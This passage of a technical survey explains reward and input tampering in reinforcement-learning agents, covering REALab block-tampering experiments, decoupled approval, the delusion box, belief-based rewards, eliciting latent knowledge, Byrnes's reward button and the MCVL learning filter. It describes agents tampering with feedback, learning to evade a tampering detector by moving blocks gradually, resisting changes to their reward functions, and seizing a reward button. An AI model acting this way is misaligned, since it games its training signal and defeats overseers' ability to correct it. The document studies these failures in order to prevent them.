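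Both uninfluenceable designs can take a lot of computation. They also give weaker guarantees than TI-ignoring planning, since they don't rule out harmful ways of gathering information. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process. It would then plan for what it might learn, but wouldn't resist people who changed how it learns. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function.

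### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that a planner that predicts its reward has an incentive to tamper with it. Scoring plans with the current evaluator removes that incentive. The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the function the agent should run. For example, a designer who wants an agent to satisfy a person has to refer to that person's preferences without giving the agent a reason to make the person easier to satisfy.

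In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski points out that an agent with a current evaluator still needs a definition of how much a person likes a plan, and that the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Dewey proposed averaging over candidate utility functions, but this doesn't obviously help because it isn't clear how to set up the uncertainty correctly. Designers could punish known forms of manipulation, but they would have to anticipate every new form that a more capable agent might find.

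Demski also doubts that more feedback would solve the problem. An accurate model of the process that produces the feedback predicts it at least as well as a model of what people want. Where the two differ, as when someone has manipulated a supervisor, the first model's predictions fit the feedback better. One objection is that the order of training may matter. If an agent came to value diamonds before it knew anything about its training, later feedback might do little to replace that goal. Demski tentatively thinks that order probably has little effect in large neural networks. The disagreement is partly about how such networks learn, which can't be determined from a causal diagram.

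The hard problem can appear even when nobody can change the utility function. Demski imagines an AI that is supposed to do whatever an ideal human society would decide under ideal conditions. The AI can't fully simulate this society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. But the society might build a simulation of the real world that contains an exact copy of the AI, and this copy could escape and take control of the society's decisions.

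The copy reasons exactly as the AI does. If the AI plans to take control and make the society's wishes easy to satisfy, the copy does too. The AI then has to conclude that the ideal society would have wishes that are easy to satisfy, which makes its own utility function easy to maximize. The AI can influence its utility function this way without touching any hardware or speaking to anyone.

As a remedy, Demski suggests that the AI ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function and consider only their effects on the real world. This resembles the indifference of a TI-ignoring planner. It also resembles causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, not by what else it is evidence for. Demski warns that this picture is probably too simple.

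### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Two DeepMind papers from 2020 moved the study of feedback tampering from theory to experiment. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world with no secure channel for rewards, because all feedback passes through physical objects that the agent can move. The main type of object is a pair of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number. To send a reward of 3, the software shifts one block to the corresponding position, and the agent then reads the distance. Pushing that block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts all later readings.

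In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the game, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first. The researchers score the agent on the apples it actually collects, and can compare that score with the rewards it reads from the blocks.

An ordinary reward-maximizing agent walked straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. Another agent received ratings of each action's long-term value and maximized only the immediate rating. It collected apples as intended until its route brought it next to a block, which it picked up. Kumar and colleagues explain that this agent had no reason to seek out the blocks, but could gain at once by moving a block that was already within reach.

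### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tried to remove the remaining incentive by separating the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor rates. They see current-evaluator planning as a related idea, because a simulated action can't directly affect the reward function that scores it. Their own agents maximize immediate approval without simulating futures, and the supervisor bases that approval on an action's long-term consequences.

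At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second. The learning algorithm then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose the agent picks up an apple half the time and pushes a block the other half. The supervisor rates these actions 1 and 0, but pushing the block adds 10 to the next rating the agent reads. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it sees a rating of 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to push the block. With decoupling, the extra 10 points are added to half the ratings of each action. The average rating is then 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so the agent learns to pick up apples.

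For policy-gradient learning, the expected update splits into two parts:

E[ δ × ∇log π(k | s) ] + E[ c ] × E[ ∇log π(k | s) ]

- δ is the supervisor's true rating of action k, the one the agent asked about.
- c is the amount that tampering adds to the rating.
- ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the policy's parameters that would make k more likely in state s.

The second part is a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. Its last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so on average only the true ratings affect learning. The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, whichever action the agent asks about.

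Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab on the apple task. They counted a game as involving tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Games with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
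| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often agents move them by accident. Approval with no lookahead accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary rewards, and decoupling cuts the remaining tampering to roughly a half or a third. Each result is the average of two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the agents trained on ordinary rewards.

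The detector was a neural network that penalized tampering and ended the game when its estimated probability of tampering was above 50%. It had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the game in 46% of episodes.

These experiments used very good supervision. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a person would have to judge actions that the agent never takes. Training also took about 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating per second would need more than three years to give 100 million.

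Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical assumption can fail too. An action might raise only its own rating, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. Decoupling doesn't cancel this effect, because the extra approval goes only to the action that caused it. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the method could still work if the agent rarely tried such actions, but they left the proof to later research. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still called it an important next step to develop practical algorithms for their own designs and test them in worlds where tampering is possible.

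## What the evaluator is allowed to see

Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that earns a reward for reaching its destination. The car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The reward function and the feedback that trains it are unchanged, and the function works correctly, but on false information. They call this input tampering, as opposed to function tampering, and newer work on wireheading, such as *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), still refers to the distinction.

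An agent tampers with its camera input if it pushes the relation between the picture and the things the task is about, such as the positions of the diamonds, outside the range the designer intended. For example, it might hold a photograph in front of the lens. Changing the picture just by turning around is not tampering.

### Pictures on the lens

In a third version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares at a time. The reward function receives the same image and counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. When the agent steps on a certain square, it adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The fake diamonds move with the agent, and if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

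Suppose the goal area fills the camera's view and the game lasts 20 steps. An honest policy delivers a diamond at step 4 and keeps it in view. A tampering policy tapes on four pictures and reaches the goal area at step 12.

| Policy | Score from the latest image | Score from the actual board |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 17 | 17 |
| Tape on four pictures | 4 × 9 = 36 | 0 |

A planner that scores expected images with its current evaluator will tape pictures of diamonds where its camera will see them. It gives step i the score R(Oᵢ; θₜ), where Oᵢ is the image it expects to receive at that step and θₜ is the evaluator's current settings. Changing the settings gains nothing, but the agent can still influence the images, and the current evaluator gives four points to any image with four diamonds in it, whether the diamonds are real or pictures.

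In a causal influence diagram, the agent's first action affects the camera, the camera affects the next image, and the image affects the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim (claim 6) that an ordinary reward-maximizing agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. Fixing the reward function leaves this path in place. The designer can't fix the camera in the same way, because a planner can run a reward function on any image, but to run a camera it needs a whole world for the camera to record.

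The same weakness affects robots that plan towards a goal image. Holding a photograph of the finished scene in front of the camera would improve a plan's score if the world model could predict what the camera would see.

An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs the images to navigate. If the reward function uses a separate camera, the agent loses no information by covering it.

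### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would fool themselves if they had complete control over their inputs. Their delusion box is an imaginary device between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program d to the box. The world returns an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). At first, the program passes everything through unchanged.

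They compared four agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable world that fits its history and would need unlimited computing power. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
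| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen once | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its next observation correctly | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more possible worlds it has ruled out | Only one moment, a fixed number of steps ahead | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because the reward might be as high as 1 in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% if the agent would average 0.5 without using the box, and 91% if it would average 0.9.

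The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It applies a fixed function to its observations, much as a current-evaluator planner does, but it still uses the box if faking success is quicker than achieving it. For example, if three fake observations would satisfy the function and real success takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box's existence.

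The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations it can't predict, and the real world is a better source of these than its own program's output. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs, and the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an idealized version that already knows which world it is in.

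The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up their real observations to use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only the reward and still receives its other observations, so it can keep watching for threats. In a further version, the world can overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

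Curiosity keeps an agent out of the delusion box, but as Hibbard objects in *Model-based Utility Functions*, most designers want their agents to do something other than learn. An agent with an ordinary task needs an evaluator that the box can't fool, and one way to get it is to let the evaluator use more than the latest observation.

### The latest observation and the full history

Scoring the latest observation works when the agent can't interfere with the sensor, as in most board games. Elsewhere, designers could add more sensors. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when they see food. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the person would fool all three. Taylor and colleagues doubt that ever more elaborate sensors can keep up with highly capable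 systems. They would rather have a system that gives a low score to any plan for fooling all the sensors at once.

Designers could also train the evaluator to recognize tricks. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a network that has learned from examples to tell when someone is building a bridge. If the agent plays a video of bridge-building in front of its camera, the network gives it a high score. Training the network on such videos, labelled as failures, would help only against videos, and new tricks could still work, especially if the agent keeps learning after the network's training ends.

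An evaluator can also score the full history of actions and observations, as in Dewey's observation-utility maximizer. On the small board, a programmer could have the evaluator count diamonds only in images taken while the lens was clear, and the tampering policy would score 0. The history has to include actions, because a faked sequence of observations can look just like a real one. This was the problem with Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which judged its entire sequence of observations.

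Everitt and colleagues' seventh claim is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. One such function rewards the agent only as long as its actions match that policy. In their example, the agent gets its reward only if it goes up one step, then goes right, and then stops.

This proves that a safe function exists, but it doesn't help much in practice, because anyone who could write down the right policy could install it directly. A useful function would have to accept good solutions and reject tricks even when its designer hadn't thought of them.

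A history-based function doesn't prevent function tampering, since the original function can't penalize anything after the agent has replaced it. The planner still has to score the future with its current function, so the two methods work best together.

### The agent's beliefs

A planning agent already summarizes its history in a belief state, which it uses to make predictions. The belief state may be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal numbers of a neural network. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the internal states of the Dreamer agents as belief states of this kind. A belief-based planner scores step i as R(Bᵢ; θₜ), where Bᵢ is the belief state it expects to have at that step.

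After taping on the pictures, the agent sees four diamonds in the goal area, but an accurate world model still places the real diamond where the agent left it. The model needs that information to predict what the camera will show if the pictures come off. A reward function that reads the diamond's position from the belief state gives the tampering policy no reward.

Scoring the agent's belief state works only if the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going, because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes. The reward function can encourage the agent to find out how the task is going by giving reward only when the belief state clearly shows that the task is complete.

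The reward function also has to read the belief state correctly. Suppose the belief state consists of two numbers, the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and the probability that it isn't, and the reward is the first number. If the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is there, its belief state is (0.9, 0.1) and its reward is 0.9. Ordinary further training of the world model can reverse the order of the two numbers, through no fault of the agent. The agent would then be exactly as confident as before, but its belief state would be (0.1, 0.9) and its reward would be 0.1. It could raise the reward to 1 by taking the diamond out of the goal area.

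This is another case of time-inconsistency, and the planner's assumptions about its later choices matter in the same way as before:

- **Claim 8:** a TI-considering planner with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model.
- **Claim 9:** a TI-ignoring planner has no instrumental goal to influence its world model.

Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the world model is private in the earlier sense. The TI-considering planner might resist training that would make its predictions more accurate, or it could accept the training and make sure that someone adjusts the reward function to match. The TI-ignoring planner accepts new training but has no reason to prevent a harmful change of format, so the designers have to update the reward function themselves.

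Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering, provided that the reward function interprets the beliefs accurately. If it doesn't, the agent may get a high score by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

### Utility computed from the modelled world

The idea of belief-based rewards comes from Hibbard, who started from an observation about people. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they're reasonably happy. That judgment depends on a mental model of the dogs, not on what Hibbard can see. Watching a film doesn't change this model, because Hibbard knows the events in the film are make-believe.

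A model-based utility function works in two steps. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from what the model implies about the world:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

- h is the agent's history of actions and observations.
- q is the world model it has learned.
- z is one possible course of events inside the model, including events the agent didn't see, and the sum runs over all of them.
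- u_q(h, z) is the utility if z is what happened.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent gets a point each time it correctly guesses the next position of a switch. The switch is either on or off, and every four steps it moves to a random position. The agent can see the switch through a sensor, but it can also replace the sensor reading with any value. An agent that watches the switch predicts three positions out of four with certainty and guesses the fourth, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that permanently fakes the reading loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. A utility function that compared the guesses with the sensor reading would give the faking agent a perfect score.

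The agent keeps its sensor working because it needs accurate estimates to choose well. In a fully predictable world, it no longer has this reason once it has learned an accurate model, because it can then work out everything without the sensor. Hibbard demonstrated the approach with two small examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes describing the target in words, pictures or other data, and having the agent search its model for something that fits. For example, if the utility is 1 whenever John Smith is healthy, the agent has to identify both John Smith and health in its model. The description may fit nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, but doesn't explain how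 the matching would work.

An accurate model also doesn't stop an agent from changing the people whose values it serves. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes giving no value to an action if people rate the same events more highly after it than they would have before, because the increase would have come from a change in the people, not in the events. The agent learns this rule from past actions, so how well it protects against new forms of manipulation depends on how well the agent generalizes.

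### Finding the goal in a learned model

Demski discusses a version in which the agent learns its goal from examples. The agent first learns a model of the world purely to make good predictions. A separate classifier then learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. If the agent considers a new way of fooling its camera, the classifier should reject it because there is no bridge in the model.

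People have to label the examples, so "bridge-building" could have its intended meaning or it could mean "the particular situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system". As with other kinds of feedback, the second definition fits the data at least as well as the first. More negative examples can't rule it out, because none of them were labelled as bridge-building.

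Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up examples, including ones set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The two definitions give different answers there. But people could judge such examples only if the system could explain its model in terms they understand, which is itself a hard problem.

The match between the evaluator and the agent's model can also fail later, when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

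De Blanc proposed translating the old goal into the new model using the mapping that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers it has five. The mapping matches the left end with the left end and the right end with the right end, so the agent still goes to the right end. The new middle cell maps about equally to the old second and third cells. If the goal had been the old third cell, the new fourth cell would have been worth 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models.

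In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. They assume that both models make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and that each model's hidden variables fully explain how the two sets are related. A hidden variable in the first model is then guaranteed to be a function of those in the second if and only if each set of observations alone determines it. For example, two distant parts of a gas have the same temperature, so either part reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

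The theorem tolerates small errors, which matters because real concepts rarely meet its conditions exactly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a first answer" to the question of whether models can differ so much that their concepts don't translate. However, many pairs of observations have no variable that meets the theorem's conditions. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find that translation before an evaluator can use it.

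### When the model contains the deception, and when it doesn't

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to find such a translation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical network that predicts what security cameras will show. If a plan would tamper with the cameras, the network's internal state may contain that information even though the predicted images look normal. The task is to train a second network to report the tampering.

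According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the second network might learn to translate the first network's internal state directly into human terms, or it might learn to work out what a person would conclude from the predicted images. Both methods give the same answers when people judge the images correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. If a thief steals a diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place, direct translation would report the theft, but the simulated person would be fooled. *ELK prize results* points out that the simulation gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or stolen, because the images are identical.

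Detecting tampering may be easier than extracting other kinds of knowledge. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests looking at why several sensors agree. In genuine cases, they may agree for the same reason as in trusted examples, whereas in faked ones they agree because something has tampered with them. This requires more than one yes-or-no measurement, and the paper calls the idea quite speculative.

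All of these methods need a model that represents the real diamond. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem is unsolvable otherwise. Training a model to predict observations favors representing the diamond only if the diamond could affect a future observation. In the gridworld it can, because the pictures on the lens can come off. If they were permanent and covered the whole view, the images would be the same wherever the diamond was. The model could then stop tracking the diamond without making any wrong predictions, and no evaluator could recover the diamond's position from the model's state.

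## When a learned value function does the scoring

Even an evaluator with all the information it needs can score only the states that a rollout reaches, and most rollouts end long before the task does. Many planners account for the rest with a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. The score of a rollout of n steps is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

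- r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards for the n simulated steps.
- γ is the discount factor.
- sₙ is the state in which the simulation stops.
- V(sₙ) is the estimated value of everything that happens after that.

Suppose a robot plans two steps ahead, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can pick up litter for 1 point per step and end in a spot with an estimated value of 5, or it can walk towards a parcel depot for no immediate reward and end in a spot with an estimated value of 10. Picking up litter scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95, and walking to the depot scores 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Without the value estimates, the robot would compare 1.9 with 0 and pick up litter. Hatch and Boots point out in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* that an accurate value function effectively lets a planner with a short horizon reason about an infinite future.

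The value estimate can easily outweigh the simulated rewards. If every step earns 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, all future discounted rewards total 100. A five-step rollout accounts for about 5 of those points and the value function supplies the other 95, so the planner is mostly searching for a high value estimate.

### Balancing two kinds of error

Longer rollouts make the planner less dependent on the value function but more dependent on the world model, whose errors build up with each step. As a remedy, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem* (Littman and colleagues, 2019) proposes a model that predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyzes planners whose model and value function are both approximate, and finds that designers can improve performance by trading off the two errors.

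A planner can blend learned values with its simulations instead of using a single cut-off point between them. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces a parameter λ that sets the weight given to each. The algorithm changes λ during training so that it relies less on simulation as the value estimates improve.

The value function usually comes from experience, through temporal-difference learning. Like Q-learning, the algorithm moves its old estimate V(s) part of the way towards a target after each step. The target here is the reward r that arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′:

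V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α, between 0 and 1, is the size of the correction. If a state leads to more reward than expected, its value rises, and over time the increase spreads to the states that lead to it. The update uses whatever reward arrived, so tampering affects it in the same way as it affects a learned one-step reward model.

Another way to get a value function is to solve many similar planning problems in advance and fit a function that predicts the value of new ones, as Farahmand, Nikovski and colleagues (2016) do in *Truncated Approximate Dynamic Programming with Task-Dependent Terminal Value*. An agent with such a value function wouldn't learn from a tampered reward, because its estimates come from problems solved beforehand. But the method requires problems that a computer can solve in advance, with reward functions it can run.

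### Is reward the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect an agent to pursue reward just because it learned its values from reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating a pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

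The argument is that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press probably strengthens computations about rubbish, bins and arm movements. The robot may later work out that the button causes this strengthening, but its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button, so it goes on collecting rubbish. It may even have a reason to avoid pressing the button, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying up.

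Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, even if that policy involves tampering. Turner replies that this guarantee has little to do with real agents because it depends on exploring everything, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. This is a good reason to doubt that tampering is inevitable, but it doesn't apply when an agent could easily come across a way to tamper, such as a settings square on a small board.

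A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't use a world model. Turner also acknowledged in 2025 that a language model may already be able to reason about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and that training could then strengthen that reasoning too.

Critics reply that planners do optimize reward, citing AlphaZero's search for winning moves. Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for reward. But Turner doesn't think AlphaZero as a whole is such a system, and thinks a search that relies on a neural network to evaluate positions would probably not produce a reward optimizer.

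Part of this disagreement comes from using "reward optimizer" in two senses. AlphaZero's search favours futures that score highly under its winning rule, so in that sense the critics are right. But no move in Go can earn the reward for a win without winning, so AlphaZero's play can't show whether it would choose reward over its task. If it could simulate someone rewriting the scoring program, it would still judge that future by the copy of the rules in its search. It would therefore optimize its reward function without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

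The critics also object that model-free training can itself produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If it has no memory and someone swaps the levers after training, it keeps pulling the old one. A network that can remember its recent rewards, and has trained on many such swaps, can switch levers after perhaps five failures in a row without further training.

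This objection is convincing because the training method alone doesn't determine what the trained network computes. But it has little bearing on tampering. The task in this example is just to pull the lever that gives reward, so an agent that wants reward and one that wants to do its task would act the same way.

### The reward button

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes an agent that plans with a learned value function. The agent also learns a world model and a model of its immediate rewards. It can't run the true reward function on imagined futures, so it learns what is rewarding only by receiving rewards.

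Byrnes pictures this agent as a planner with desires and a little demon, representing the learning algorithm, that edits them. The planner follows the plan that its value function rates highest. Afterwards, the demon compares that rating with the reward that arrived. If the planner rated an outcome at 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the rating of whatever the planner had in mind at the time. The whole system tends towards more reward, but at any given moment the planner pursues whatever its value function rates highly, which may not be reward.

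*Reward button alignment* applies this explanation to an agent whose reward function is connected to a button on a wall. Someone presses the button a few times while the agent watches on video. The agent sees each press just before the reward arrives, so its value function comes to rate button presses highly. People can then offer it presses in return for work. In Byrnes's example, they give the agent an account containing $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. They would wait a year before pressing the button, to check for anything illegal or underhand.

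Byrnes stresses that the agent has to experience a few presses, because telling it about the button isn't enough. Similarly, people get addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. The temporal-difference rule shows why. Suppose a robot's value function assigns 1 to putting rubbish in the bin and 0 to pressing the button, but a press brings a reward of 10. For simplicity, each trial ends after one action, and α is 0.1.

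| Experience so far | Value of binning rubbish | Value of pressing the button | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the button | 1 | 0 | Rubbish |
| One accidental press | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Two accidental presses | 1 | 1.9 | Button |

Byrnes calls reward-button alignment a terrible plan. An agent that could seize the button would want to, and would want to stop people from ever taking it back. It would want someone to press the button, which isn't quite the same as wanting reward. It might see no point in breaking open the wall and connecting the wires behind it, since nobody would be pressing the button. But if it did this once and received the reward, its value function would change, and it would want to do it again.

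How much protection this offers depends on the agent's design. In Byrnes's agent, the world model can predict that pressing the button brings reward while the value function stays the same. Some other planners rely on the world model to predict reward. If such a planner could predict rewards from an accurate description of the button, it could plan to press the button without having tried it.

The protection also depends on how the value function rates situations the agent has never encountered, which Byrnes admits is hard to predict. The value function might rate an untried form of tampering highly because it resembles something that was rewarding before. Continued learning would correct many such mistakes, since the agent would try the plan and find it less rewarding than expected. But the correction would come too late if the agent can't undo the plan, such as editing its own reward function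 or sending copies of itself elsewhere.

Byrnes also expects a planner that understands its situation to sabotage the demon by default, because a change in its desires would interfere with its current goals. A TI-considering planner has the same incentive to preserve its reward function.

The value function starts out random, so it would be useless if it never learned from reward. If it learned perfectly from every reward the agent could get, it would also learn the value of tampering. Byrnes calls this a catch-22. A designer would therefore want the agent to learn from some rewards and not from others.

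### A filter on learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a filter that makes this choice. They present the method, MCVL, as a practical way to judge changes to an agent by what the agent values now, an idea that earlier work had left largely theoretical.

The agents in the experiments learn Q-values and choose actions without simulating the future. The filter, however, treats two possible future versions of the agent as candidate policies, simulates both, and scores them with the agent's current evaluator.

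An agent of this kind stores its experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a new one arrives, MCVL works like this:

1. Compare the reward with the prediction of a learned reward model. If they are close, store the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new experience, for the same number of steps.
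3. Simulate both resulting policies from the same starting states.
4. Score the rollouts with the n-step formula, using the agent's present reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
5. If the copy that trained on the new experience scores at least as high as the other, store the experience. If it scores lower, discard the experience and restart the episode.
6. Train the real agent and its reward model on a sample from the buffer.

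Box Moving, a small game that Opryshko and colleagues designed, illustrates how the filter works. The agent moves up and down a corridor, and stepping on arrows pushes a box up or down. The designer wants the box to go up. But a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it, and an agent that keeps returning there also keeps pushing the box down.

Suppose the agent first learned in a version without the faulty cell, so its estimator gives 1 point for each push up and −1 for each push down. The copy that trains on the 5-point experience learns to revisit the cell. If it pushes the box down 15 times in a rollout, it scores −15 before discounting, because the frozen estimator doesn't include the extra points. The other copy pushes the box up 15 times and scores 15, so the filter discards the experience.

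In a control version of the game, the 5-point cell is at the top, where stepping on it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. The filter accepted every experience in this version, and the agent learned the best policy. A surprising reward therefore only triggers a check, and whether the filter accepts an experience depends on what the agent would do after learning from it.

### The 2ε guarantee

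How reliable the filter is depends on how accurate its scores are. Write J(π) for the true expected return of policy π, meaning the total discounted reward under the intended reward function, and Ĵ(π) for the filter's estimate of it. The evaluator is ε-accurate if, for every policy under consideration,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε

Opryshko and colleagues prove that a filter with such an evaluator has two properties:

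- It rejects every experience that would make the trained copy worse than the other by more than 2ε.
- It never rejects an experience that would make the trained copy better than the other by more than 2ε.

The factor of 2 is there because the two scores can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose ε is 3 and learning from an experience would lower the true return from 20 to 13. The estimate is then at least 17 for the copy without the experience and at most 16 for the copy with it, so the filter rejects the experience. If the true return would fall only to 15, the estimates could be 17 and 18, and the filter might accept the experience.

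When the simulation itself is exact, ε depends on two errors:

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

Here ε_R is the largest error of the reward model in any state, and ε_Q is the largest error of the value function. The standard gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, make the bound about 15.7 × ε_R + 0.21 × ε_Q. A worst-case reward error of 0.1 alone makes 2ε greater than 3, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and no policy can earn more than 20. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because the same evaluator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel.

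The theorem has two other limits. It covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out a gradual decline in which each of many accepted experiences makes the agent slightly worse. It also requires the evaluator to score the policy that has learned to tamper accurately, although the evaluator may never have trained on such behaviour. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the filter works than the theorem is.

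### Seven ways to earn a false reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. Each task offers some reward that the designer didn't intend:

| Task | What the designer wants | Where the false reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box up | A cell at the bottom pays 5 points |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Crossing it costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
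| Tomato Watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | A switch makes each rock pay 10 points |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 points |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed earns a large bonus |
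| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Lowering the front of the body at high speed earns a bonus |

The last two imitate sensor faults. In Ant, for instance, hard impacts are supposed to overload a motion sensor, which then reports too high a speed.

Before the main test, every agent trained on data without false rewards. For the gridworlds, this data came from a safe version of each game, which either had no bucket or switch or had a supervisor who was always there. The robots started with random movements in the real task, which hardly ever triggered the bonus, so they didn't need a safe version.

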